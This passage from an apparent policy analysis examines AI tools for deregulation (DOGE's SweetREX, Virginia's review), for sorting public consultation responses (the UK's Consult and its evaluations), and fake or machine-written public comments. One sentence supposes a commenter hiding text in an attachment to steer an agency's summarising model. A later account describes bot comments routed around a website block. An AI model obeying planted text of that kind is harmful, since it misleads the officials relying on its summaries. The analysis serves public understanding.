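| 9 | Explicit race-based classifications or different treatment by race | Factual at first, then legal and policy |

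Criteria 5 to 7 are worded as "high-level policy" considerations or judgments, but the slide on the model's inputs lists only legal texts, with no evidence on costs or benefits. Another slide describes plans for basic economic analysis, with a more complex version to follow in about a month. Without evidence on costs and benefits, the model would have to rely on whatever it absorbed in training. Even when a statute settles whether HUD can make landlords test smoke alarms every year, it usually doesn't establish whether the extra safety is worth $20 a flat.

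The legal criteria involve judgment too. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official said *Loper Bright* only vaguely describes the ways Congress can delegate authority, and thought a language model couldn't feasibly reach reasoned judgments about them. This is probably too pessimistic about what good models can do with a legal argument. The spreadsheet is a bigger problem, because a "no" in it looks the same whether the statute is clear or experienced lawyers would disagree about it.

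### Deletion as the default

DOGE told reviewers to treat the tool's proposed deletions as "the default case". A reviewer who wants to keep a section that the tool would delete has to write about three or four sentences explaining why it is essential. Deleting a section that the tool would keep requires about one sentence, and accepting a recommendation requires none.

The order of the steps also favors deletion. Once staff agree to delete a section, they have little left to do but record a contact and suggest a legal procedure. If they decide to keep it, they have to review it again for clauses to delete. The guide treats a substantive rewrite as a last resort.

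An administration that won an election promising fewer regulations can reasonably ask officials to defend the existing ones, and DOGE left the decisions to agency staff. But officials have to give the longest explanations on the form when they want to keep a regulation, even though an agency can usually keep one without publishing anything and has to justify a repeal. When a reviewer agrees to a deletion without comment, the spreadsheet contains only the model's reasons, and the software drafts the public justification from them. According to one slide, the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect agencies in court, though no court is known to have tested this.

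According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD regulations in under two weeks. That is more than 100 sections per working day. One employee had reportedly found several errors. DOGE hoped to eliminate about 100,000 of roughly 200,000 federal regulations. Another of its AI tools, built to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, had valued some $35,000 contracts at $34 million.

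No regulation is known to have been rescinded on SweetREX's advice. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop in 2026 that neither the documents nor the *Federal Register* shows whether HUD used the tool to write or repeal any rule. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses doesn't list SweetREX.

### The claimed 93% saving

DOGE promised in its slides to cut the time required by 93% and increase output 15-fold. Both figures match the drop from 36 hours to 2.4 that FedScoop reports. FedScoop describes these hours as the time to review more than 100,000 comments, but they appear to be the slide's totals for four steps: legal research, drafting the proposal, handling the comments and drafting the final rule.

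The former Labor Department official called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect", because the review often took weeks even for rules that the department wanted out quickly. If staff spent all 36 hours on 100,000 comments, they would have about 1.3 seconds for each and no time for the other three steps. The slide gives averages per regulatory section, so a rule with many sections would get more hours, but the estimate still looks far too low for a heavily contested rule.

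If the baseline for human work is too low but the 2.4 hours is right, the comparison understates how much time the tool saves. For example, the saving is well over 93% if people need three weeks and the tool needs an afternoon. The 2.4 hours is more doubtful than the baseline, because it leaves so little time for anyone to read the statutes, correct the draft and check that the software hasn't missed an important comment. Both numbers seem to be DOGE's estimates, and timing the work on a few real rules would be much more informative.

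Drafting is also only part of the year that a repeal typically takes, because the public needs time to comment and the White House needs time to review. If all the work on the slide took three months, a 93% cut would still leave the process at just over nine months.

### Virginia's review

Virginia has published more results than either federal programme. Its review began without AI, with staff going "line by line through the regulatory code", an adviser to the state's AI vendor told Reason. By July 2025 the state reported that it had streamlined 26.8% of its regulatory requirements and cut 47.9% of the words in its guidance documents, according to The Center Square's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*. Governor Glenn Youngkin then ordered agencies to look for further cuts with AI. VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations*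 (2025) reported that the state hired a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, on a three-month, $150,000 contract.

Vulcan put the state's regulations, statutes and case law into one database. Its software looks for overlaps and works out whether each provision comes directly from a statute or from the agency's own choice. In Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), company co-founder Tanner Jones said it might find an agency charging a $300 fine when the statute sets $200. An official can confirm an error like that in a few minutes.

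In *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, Reeve Bull, who ran Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management during the project, describes how the state used the results. The tool separated requirements that a statute demands from those an agency could change, and flagged any that might lack legal authority. It also compared Virginia with other states. For example, if Wyoming requires half as many training hours for a profession and has no evidence of worse outcomes, Virginia might be requiring too many.

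Bull says the tool could produce a very rough cost-benefit analysis in about 20 seconds, and a fuller one that searches the web for studies in 15 to 20 minutes. When it can't find a source, it makes an "educated guess" and discloses this. By comparison, Virginia's budget department has up to 45 days to prepare its policy and economic analyses of a proposed regulation, under the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026). Bull doesn't report how accurate the 20-second versions are, and suggests using them to choose which regulations deserve a closer look, which seems a suitable use for such quick analyses.

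By the time Youngkin's term ended in January 2026, Virginia had cut 35.7% of its regulatory requirements and 49.69% of the words in its guidance documents, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). So agencies cut about 30,000 of those requirements, or 8.9 percentage points, after the AI order. The office does not report how much the AI contributed, and agencies could have made many of these cuts without it.

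The tool's effect on guidance documents was probably small. It suggested shortening most of them by 10% to 50%, but the office says nearly all the reduction came from removing whole documents. Many agencies told the office they had run out of time to do more.

The 35.7% also includes calculated savings, so it is not a count of deleted rules. The departments responsible for housing and transportation account for 77% of the total reduction. The housing department had judged 98.5% of its requirements critical to public health, safety and welfare, so it measured savings instead. It calculated that changes to the building code took $24,102 off the cost of a new house, divided this by the $93,870 that regulation is thought to add, and claimed a reduction of 25.7%. The changed code took effect in January 2024, before the AI project began.

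Crediting a cheaper house is arguably more sensible than counting pages, but it makes the headline figure a poor measure of what the software achieved. The office also says its changes save Virginians more than $1.4 billion a year. Coglianese, the law professor, told VPM News that cutting text nobody reads any more may bring little economic benefit.

Virginia's report found that the state's regulations often cite only some of the statutes behind them and almost never cite federal law. The AI then has to search all of Virginia and federal law for the missing authority, which is slow and prone to false positives. SweetREX may have a similar weakness, since it fetches the statutes that a regulation cites. A section can look unauthorised just because its citations omit the statute that authorises it.

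### Finding rules that nobody needs

Old regulations get little attention. Virginia law requires agencies to review theirs every four years, but before Youngkin's reforms they often skipped the review or approved everything without much analysis, according to the state's report. Bull argues that officials naturally move on to the next problem, and that checking a model's output is much faster than producing the same analysis from scratch. If that is so, a state could review all its regulations regularly.

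In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sees "enormous potential" in using AI to search the federal code for duplicated rules and rules that depart from their statutes. The foundation supports deregulation, but it warns that an agency is usually held to the reasoning it publishes, so a fabrication in a final rule is hard to correct.

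Ohio's experience suggests the savings can be worthwhile but modest. Jon Husted, who led the state's AI review as lieutenant governor and is now a US senator, estimates that it will save $44 million and 58,000 working hours over a decade. The hours come to roughly three full-time jobs. In March 2025 Husted introduced a bill that would have AI look for redundant or outdated federal regulations every year, with officials deciding whether to repeal them.

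Coglianese thinks governments use AI too little, but says it is generally not good at judging whether a regulation works, because that is a question about cause and effect. Using a model to find references to repealed statutes is much safer, because it only has to point to each reference, and an official can look it up before anyone drafts a repeal.

A model that can match each regulation to its statute could also list the duties that Congress gave an agency but that no regulation carries out, and staff could check that list in the same way. SweetREX's guide, however, keeps the spreadsheet focused on deletions and leaves major additions for staff to write into the drafts later.

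## Sorting and summarising public comments

SweetREX groups comments by argument in a few minutes, but no public test shows how well it does this. The British government has published several tests of Consult, a similar tool that sorts replies to government consultations. Its Incubator for AI, a team of technologists, built the tool. Consult has supported 38 live consultations across ten departments, and every central department should be able to use it from 2027, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. For now, interested teams join a waiting list.

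### From submissions to a summary

Staff first collect the submissions, which arrive through web forms, by email and as attached letters. A tool that reads only the text typed into a form would miss the attachments, where organisations often put their detailed arguments.

Then staff look for duplicates. Campaign groups give their supporters a template, so thousands of submissions can be nearly identical, and staff have to decide how to count them. Suppose 600 people write their own letters in favour of a proposal, 400 write their own against it, and another 2,000 send the same letter against it. Support is 60% without the copies and 20% with them, assuming all the senders are real.

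Next, Consult generates a list of themes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of the tool, *DSIT: Consult* (2025), describes a version that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software adds background to each consultation question, and the model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The model then lists the topics raised in the responses, one batch at a time. Following further prompts, it merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

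Officials edit and approve this list. The model then ticks the themes that apply to each response separately, which is called theme mapping. Software counts the ticks, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up, alongside the original responses. Officials use the dashboard to write the summary. The manual process is similar, except that people usually draw up the themes from a sample of the responses and then do all the ticking themselves.

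Once the list of themes is approved, the model leaves out of its count any point that matches no theme, even if 300 people make it. Francis and colleagues (2024) compared themes that a model had generated and assigned with themes that people had generated and assigned. The best agreement was only 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) attributes the low score to compounded errors, since the model could not correctly assign a theme that it had failed to list.

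### What an F1 score measures

That scale is the F1 score, which penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. Suppose a list has four themes, A to D. A reviewer decides that a response mentions A and C, and the tool ticks only A. Everything the tool ticked was right, so its precision is 1. It found one of the reviewer's two themes, so its recall is 1/2. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

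F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision) = 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2/3

If the tool had ticked A and B, precision, recall and the score would all be 1/2. Consult's evaluations average the scores of individual responses, so a long letter counts no more than a one-sentence response.

The score weights every theme equally. If A is "worried about losing money" and C is "the assessment form can't record a condition that comes and goes", the tool gets 2/3 whether it misses A or C. Officials probably expected A, but C could lead them to fix the form.

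The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is right, though people often disagree about themes. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions and agreed on the themes only 62% of the time. They matched a senior colleague's answers 70% to 73% of the time, and the tool matched them 62% of the time.

### The disability benefits consultation

The largest published test of Consult used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked the tool's themes for 87,738 responses, each one person's answer to one of 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked each of 17,000 responses. In the second, one reviewer checked each of the other 70,738.

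By two measures, Consult's themes matched a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' themes matched each other. The F1 score was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical themes for 65%. But when reviewers did change the themes, they usually changed them a lot. If the unchanged 73% scored 1, the rest must have averaged only about 0.3 to produce the overall 0.816.

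The median review took 19 seconds. That is long enough to read most of these responses, since those reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words. Reviewers may not also have had time to go through the list for themes the tool had missed.

The department had to generate the themes before the consultation closed, so late responses might have raised new concerns. A check of 3,400 responses after the closing date gave a score of 0.849, which suggests that they mostly didn't.

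### How much of the agreement is anchoring

Reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. People's judgments tend to shift towards the first answer they see (anchoring), so reviewers may have accepted themes they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

The score of 0.710 is also an imperfect human baseline. Both reviewers started from the same ticks, which probably made their answers more similar. The two headline scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes between the two. If that feedback made the themes clearer, two reviewers would probably also have agreed more in the second phase.

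The Department for Transport, which built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, has better evidence on this point. The tool scored 0.75 when analysts had labelled the responses without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when they corrected its answers instead. The two tests used different consultations, so easier material may explain part of the gap. Still, the blind score of 0.75 is probably the better single measure of such a tool. It is a respectable score, because on questions that two people had labelled, the tool generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, or better.

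For the benefits consultation, the Incubator for AI separately tested the tool on responses that came through a campaign website. In the first phase, the tool scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the human reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, the tool scored 0.86. The evaluation calls the results "sufficiently encouraging" but doesn't clearly explain the increase.

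Reviewers apparently saw the tool's answers in both phases, so simple anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The themes may have improved, the second group of responses may have been easier to label, or reviewers may have become readier to accept the tool's answers. The Incubator could have told these explanations apart by asking some second-phase reviewers to label a few hundred responses without seeing those answers.

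An earlier evaluation, on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, also let reviewers see the tool's answers. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool scored 0.76 there, reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged, and the median review time was 23 seconds.

| Test | Did reviewers see the tool's answers first? | F1, tool against people |
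|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, single review | Yes | 0.816 |
| Benefits campaign, first phase | Yes | about 0.42 and 0.46 |
| Benefits campaign, second phase | Yes | about 0.86 |
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Department for Transport, blind | No | 0.75 |
| Department for Transport, live | Yes | 0.93 |

### Missing themes and rare concerns

In the benefits evaluation, reviewers added 19,047 themes to Consult's answers and removed 6,498, almost three additions for every removal. The Incubator for AI suggests that people are more inclined than the tool to include a theme, but the tool may just be missing themes. The true number of omissions could be higher than the additions show, because checking a ticked theme against the response is easier than searching the rest of the list for a missing one.

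The Incubator also tested whether these corrections changed the ranking of themes, because it reasoned that officials care more about which concerns are most common than about whether 280 or 300 people raised one. Themes moved by half a place on average, and only four of the 140 moved more than two places. The test left out themes with fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, because a few extra ticks can move a rare theme several places. This is statistically sensible, but on a question with 5,000 responses, the test would ignore a concern shared by 249 people.

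The Scottish evaluation had no such cut-off, and its rankings moved more. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. On another question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the reviewers' corrections, B had 329 and A had 250. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three themes on that question as unchanged. The same three themes did stay on top, but their order changed, so an official relying on Consult's uncorrected counts would have reported A, not B, as the most common view.

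Consult also rarely applied the label "Other" to responses that didn't fit the list. It used the label 47 times in Scotland, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so the tool had apparently recorded some people who gave an unexpected reason as having given none.

The human reviewers were partly to blame for this. They said they had sometimes chosen "Other" by mistake, and that the tool's first, longer list had already included most of the missing themes. They wished they had changed its suggestions less. They also found approving the list tiring and worried about getting it wrong because they couldn't edit it later. But some of their changes were clearly useful, such as splitting a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic. Officials knew what the decision would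 depend on, which the tool could not have inferred from the responses alone.

For the benefits consultation, the Incubator also checked whether Consult worked less well for disabled people. Reviewers changed the themes it assigned to 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% from people who did not. The F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815 respectively. Reviewers marked "None of the above" for 4.41% and 4.39% of responses, so the list of themes seems to have covered both groups equally well.

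This is good evidence against a large overall bias. But the check puts everyone who reported a disability in one group, so it could miss a problem that affected only, for example, people with learning disabilities. It also uses reviewers' corrections as the standard, so a response that both the tool and the reviewers misread would count as a success.

### Whose views reach a summary

Many officials will skip theme mapping and ask a model to summarise the comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 models on this task. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked the respondents whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The summaries represented the views of respondents who said yes less well than those of other respondents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the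 gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. For these opinions, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so small group size doesn't fully explain the shortfall. The shortfall is fairly small, though, and the scores come from a model trained on human ratings. The model's scores matched people's judgments only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48).

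Consistent small gaps can still matter, because an unusual comment may be the only one to make its point. In the main experiment, which used up to 300 opinions per question, the summaries stopped improving after about 100 opinions. A model given many more comments probably doesn't use them all.

The order of the material can also affect how well a summary represents each speaker. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, then tested how much of each speech could be reconstructed from the summary. Most of the models underrepresented speakers in the middle of a debate, and two small ones often left them out completely. GPT-5 showed little of this bias. Speakers of languages other than English were also represented less well, even when the model worked from official English translations.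 Left-of-centre parties were represented better than others.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the bias from speaking order. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced this bias, but the gaps between parties and languages remained. The study of 18 models found no meaningful effect of order, but perhaps only because the opinions it used were short.

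Consult avoids this problem during theme mapping, because the model reads one response at a time. Order could still affect the themes themselves, because the model generates them from batches of responses. An official who pastes 200 emails into a chatbot has no protection at either stage, and may not notice if the summary leaves out email 90.

### Models that disagree about the same comments

Sorting comments by argument requires a judgement about what each one is mainly about, even if every comment is processed carefully. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models were 91% to 96% accurate at telling support from opposition, but when they were free to name the main argument, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments.

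That figure overstates the disagreement. A convenience store worker wrote that minimum stock levels would leave fresh food to spoil, and the models labelled this "small store burden", "inventory waste" and, twice, "small business impact". All of these are fair descriptions, but they would still lead an official to different responses. A complaint about waste might suggest a lower minimum for perishable food, while one about small businesses might suggest an exemption.

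When the researchers supplied a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts, all four models agreed on 29.9% of comments. Their accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%, so models that appear equally good at detecting support can differ widely in how well they identify arguments. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides some disagreements rather than resolving them, because a model has to put a comment with two arguments into one category. Consult has an advantage here because it can assign several themes to a comment.

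The choice of method therefore affects what officials learn from the comments. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge reached a similar conclusion after analysing 63 United Nations documents in four ways. Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that they found no technical test for deciding which was best. A department that publishes a summary should at least publish the theme list and name the model it used.

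### Counting opinions and analysing arguments

Some US agencies use models for the simpler job of classifying comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

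Models are good at labelling comments as for or against a proposal, as the food benefits study found, but these labels leave out most of what an agency needs. In a hypothetical example, an agency proposes to require carbon monoxide alarms in rented homes and receives 1,000 comments, 880 in favour and 120 against. Of the opponents, 70 are landlords who object to the cost. The other 50 want a stricter rule because the proposal leaves out mobile homes. The label "oppose" covers both groups, though a change that satisfied one would annoy the other.

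The most useful comment is from a retired engineer who supports the rule but points out that the alarms it specifies stop working below 5°C, and that many boilers are in unheated garages. The model correctly labels this "support", so it is counted as one of 880 supportive comments. Theme mapping would do better only if the list had a suitable theme. A US agency has to answer significant comments, not count votes, so it needs to find the engineer's letter much more than it needs to know that support is 88%.

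Advocacy groups also count the opinions in public comments. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, used four models to classify comments on a 2025 proposal by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to narrow its fair lending rules. *The People of America Said No* (Lam, Mugge-Durum and Akinwumi, 2026) reports that between 93% and 96% of 702 substantive comments opposed each of the three main changes. The bureau adopted the changes anyway, and the alliance cites the opposition as a reason to withdraw them.

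The count is decent evidence of what these commenters wanted. It can't show that the bureau was wrong, because people choose whether to comment, so commenters may not resemble the public, and because an unpopular rule can still be lawful. A list of the best objections, with the bureau's reply to each, would be much more relevant to judging whether the bureau was wrong.

The method also excluded most comments. Of the 64,502 the group started with, 21,755 were copies of a template, and the 702 it analysed were less than 2% of the rest. The group defined a substantive comment as one of at least 250 words, which would have excluded a 200-word note from a bank with figures on rejected loans.

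The Department for Transport's guidance tells officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt", partly because people make labelling errors too. The department's tool also looks for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". An agency that only wants to know how people feel could still use simple labels, as long as it doesn't treat them as an analysis of the comments.

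### Reading every submission

Without these tools, officials sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, and the Department for Transport advises its staff to base the list of themes on 100 to 200 responses. A concern that one person in 500 raises will probably not appear in a sample of that size. A model can go through every response at both stages without fatigue. In Consult's early test, the two advisers skipped responses, misplaced labels or made similar slips 29 times in 1,200, while the tool made no such errors.

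The tools are also much faster and cheaper. *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult took about two hours to group the replies to a water industry review that received more than 50,000. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that existing methods can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation. The Department for Transport expects to save 50% to 70% of the total cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. This estimate includes the work that people still do, so it is more useful than the claim that Consult is 400 times cheaper, which covers only the labelling.

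Sorting comments quickly can help the public as well as save money. If officials learn in the first week that a proposal would harm a group they hadn't considered, they can still change it, but after five months ministers may already have announced the policy. Scottish reviewers said Consult gave them more time to think about what the responses meant.

*AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (PublicTechnology, 2025) reports that a minister promoting the tool said AI could do such work "quicker and better". There is very strong evidence that these tools are quicker. They seem to be about as good as people at mapping themes, but worse at noticing what is missing from the list of themes.

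Software can process a response without an official reading it, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges legal concerns about whether officials will still properly read and consider every response. When the department used Consult's software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, staff still had to read them all to write the report, according to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*. Staff can reasonably read 800 responses, but officials who receive 50,000 have to choose which ones to read.

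The Department for Transport suggests spending staff time on the list of themes and on reading responses for the final report, and treats a formal check of the model's ticks as optional. Najera and colleagues would have people read the comments on which several models disagree. Even with the experts' list, the four models chose three or four different themes for 156 of the 1,260 comments. An official could read those 156 in a day or two, and would probably learn more from them than from approving several thousand ticks at 19 seconds each.

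## Fake, mass-produced and manipulative comments

An accurate summary of 50,000 comments can still mislead officials if thousands of the people named as commenters never wrote one. Discussions of AI and public comments often confuse four practices. Some people use a chatbot to put their own view into words. Organised campaigns use software to reword one message many times for supporters to send. Some senders use invented names, or the names of people who never agreed to it. A few senders may write text to mislead the software that reads the comments.

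The harm depends on how officials use the comments. A US agency writing a regulation is supposed to weigh the arguments in them. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require the agency to consider how many comments it received. Elected boards, legislators and journalists, however, often do consider the number.

Suppose a state proposes to ban a pesticide within 200 metres of schools. A farm worker who struggles with written English asks a chatbot to help her explain that the spray drifts furthest in the afternoon, when the wind picks up. The agency rightly counts one more comment and learns something useful. Then a growers' association has a model write 5,000 versions of a letter about lost income, and 5,000 growers each send one. The count is still accurate because a real grower sent each letter, though it may reflect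 good organising more than strong feelings. But the letters all contain the same argument, and the varied wording makes that harder for the agency to notice.

If a pesticide maker sends the same 5,000 letters under names from a marketing list, the count becomes false. The strength of the argument about income doesn't change, but any letters that describe ruined harvests are false evidence. A commenter could also hide text in an attachment to steer the agency's model. This would barely change the count if the model labels comments one at a time, but a model that writes the summary might leave out the farm worker's point about the wind. That omission would matter most to an agency that weighs arguments.

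### Help with writing

Help with wording could be valuable to people who find official language difficult, because agencies sometimes use what commenters write. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies since 2016 and matched many of them to the final rules. Among the comments matched to provisions that an agency had added, 26% had wording that went directly into the rule, compared with about 11% for provisions that the agency had modified.

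A chatbot may not help much if it has to think of the points itself. When the researchers asked models for feedback on proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of it matched comments that people had made. The models' points were more general, with fewer citations and no first-hand experience. Most models also agreed most often with government commenters, matching up to 68% of their claims, and least often with labour unions, matching as little as 26%. Telling the models to write as particular kinds of people didn't fix this. The farm worker would probably get a much better comment by supplying her own facts than by asking the chatbot what to object to.

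### From search-and-replace to language models

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring or blocking particular websites. It received about 22 million comments, including at least ten under the name Elvis Presley. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* attributes 96% of the comments to simple search-and-replace programs. These programs swap synonyms into a template, so a sentence with eight slots and three choices for each has 3^8, or 6,561, versions.

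Both sides of the net neutrality debate manipulated the comment process. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Cornell professors Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner attribute more than 8 million comments to a campaign against net neutrality and 7 million to a single college student who supported it. Weiss counts only about 5 million supportive comments in total, which conflicts with their figure, so claims about which side cheated more deserve caution. The manipulation was easy to spot because seven repeated texts accounted for 38% of all submissions.

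About 800,000 comments were probably unique and authentic, and by some estimates more than 99% of those supported net neutrality. The FCC still repealed the rules, by three votes to two. Spangher and colleagues report that the FCC cited some comments individually in its responses, and that a later researcher recovered about 1,200 links between comments and responses. Most of the 22 million comments probably raised nothing new for the agency to answer.

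Max Weiss wanted to know whether an agency would notice machine-written comments that didn't repeat each other. In October 2019 he chose to test this on Idaho's request to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar requests from other states. The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. A program submitted them over four days, starting from an old laptop. The website blocked the laptop after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt.

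Weiss's comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the government received. He then identified and withdrew them. He also asked 108 people, who had all shown that they could recognise obvious machine text, to tell the human comments from the machine ones. They were right 49.63% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Weiss had picked the best half of the comments he read, and short comments leave little room for mistakes, but a current model would need much less selection.

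Some of the 1,001 comments described invented experience, including one from a supposed social worker with more than 35 years in Idaho. Such comments are a problem even for an agency that never counts how many support or oppose a proposal, because they can be used as evidence. The government has to reject a Medicaid request of this kind if the evidence shows that it wouldn't serve the programme's aims.

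In 2020, Kreps and Kriner had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, trained GPT-3 on them, and had the model write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Response rates to the two groups of emails differed by only 2% overall. They were almost identical on gun control and health, and slightly higher for GPT-3 on education, though that difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, response rates were lower for GPT-3's letters, but only by 4%.

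A reply suggests that the legislator's office thought the letter came from a real constituent, or at least didn't think it worth checking, but it doesn't show that the letter influenced a vote. One legislator became suspicious of a letter from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father, a mistake that newer models would rarely make.

### Ohio and Southern California

Recent cases offer much better evidence of false names than of AI-written comments. In Ohio, the developer of Crossroads Solar, a proposed 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, reviewed the public comments before a hearing in January 2026. It found at least 34, all opposing the project, from people who had apparently given a false name or lied about living in the county. Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) checked the 34 names against online directories and could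 match only one to the stated town, and an email to that person bounced. Neither the developer nor the reporters presented any evidence that AI wrote the comments.

After removing false, anonymous and duplicate comments, the developer calculated that more than 78% of commenters supported the project. It has an obvious interest in that figure, but it also reported only 44% support in the three townships where the panels would stand, which partly supports the Ohio Power Siting Board's decision in March to refuse the permit. The board acknowledged the suspect comments but found substantial opposition without them, according to Kowalski, in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. It relied heavily on objections from local governments, and one township had switched to opposing the project after a single trustee changed his mind. The fake comments may have helped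 create an impression of overwhelming opposition, but nobody has shown that they changed the result.

In a similar Ohio case in 2023, a reporter found that dozens of people named on comments in favour of fracking in state parks had never sent them. *Ohio Oil and Gas Land Management Commission must remove deceptive letters* (Becker, Grim and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case, in which the evidence again concerns the misuse of people's names, not the use of AI. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (SEJ, 2026) reports that the state's regulators had done little about fake comments by August 2026.

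In a larger case, in Southern California, people do suspect AI. In June 2025 the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged manufacturers fees on gas heaters and encouraged electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The emails were all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

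The agency's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied, of whom two said they had sent the message and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of fake emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. It was also suspicious that one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written, and that several messages apparently from different people had the same CiviClick address.

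*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's republication of a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the use of AI in the campaign as unclear, despite its headline. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this case, though he confirmed that the company offers it to personalise messages. A Sierra Club adviser doesn't believe him, but without an investigation, AI use remains unconfirmed.

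The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly mattered. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

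Takemura describes two similar cases. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments that a campaign had submitted in their names through Speak4, another firm that advertises AI. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails about a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. AI may have been used in both cases, but this has not been proven. Nobody seems to have published proof that AI wrote a large batch of comments on any particular federal rulemaking proposal in 2026.

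### A million comments from one form

The clearest distortion of a federal comment count in 2026 required only a web form on regulations.gov, the main federal website for public comments. People who attached a file to a comment had to state whether it held the views of several people or organisations. Anyone who ticked "yes" could enter a number from 1 to 999,999, which the site added to the public total of comments received without checking whether those people existed.

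In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad showed how a single submission could inflate a comment count. On the morning of 16 July 2026, a Bureau of Land Management notice about wilderness showed 310 comments. They submitted one comment with an attachment and entered 999,999 as the number of comments. By the next day, the total was over a million.

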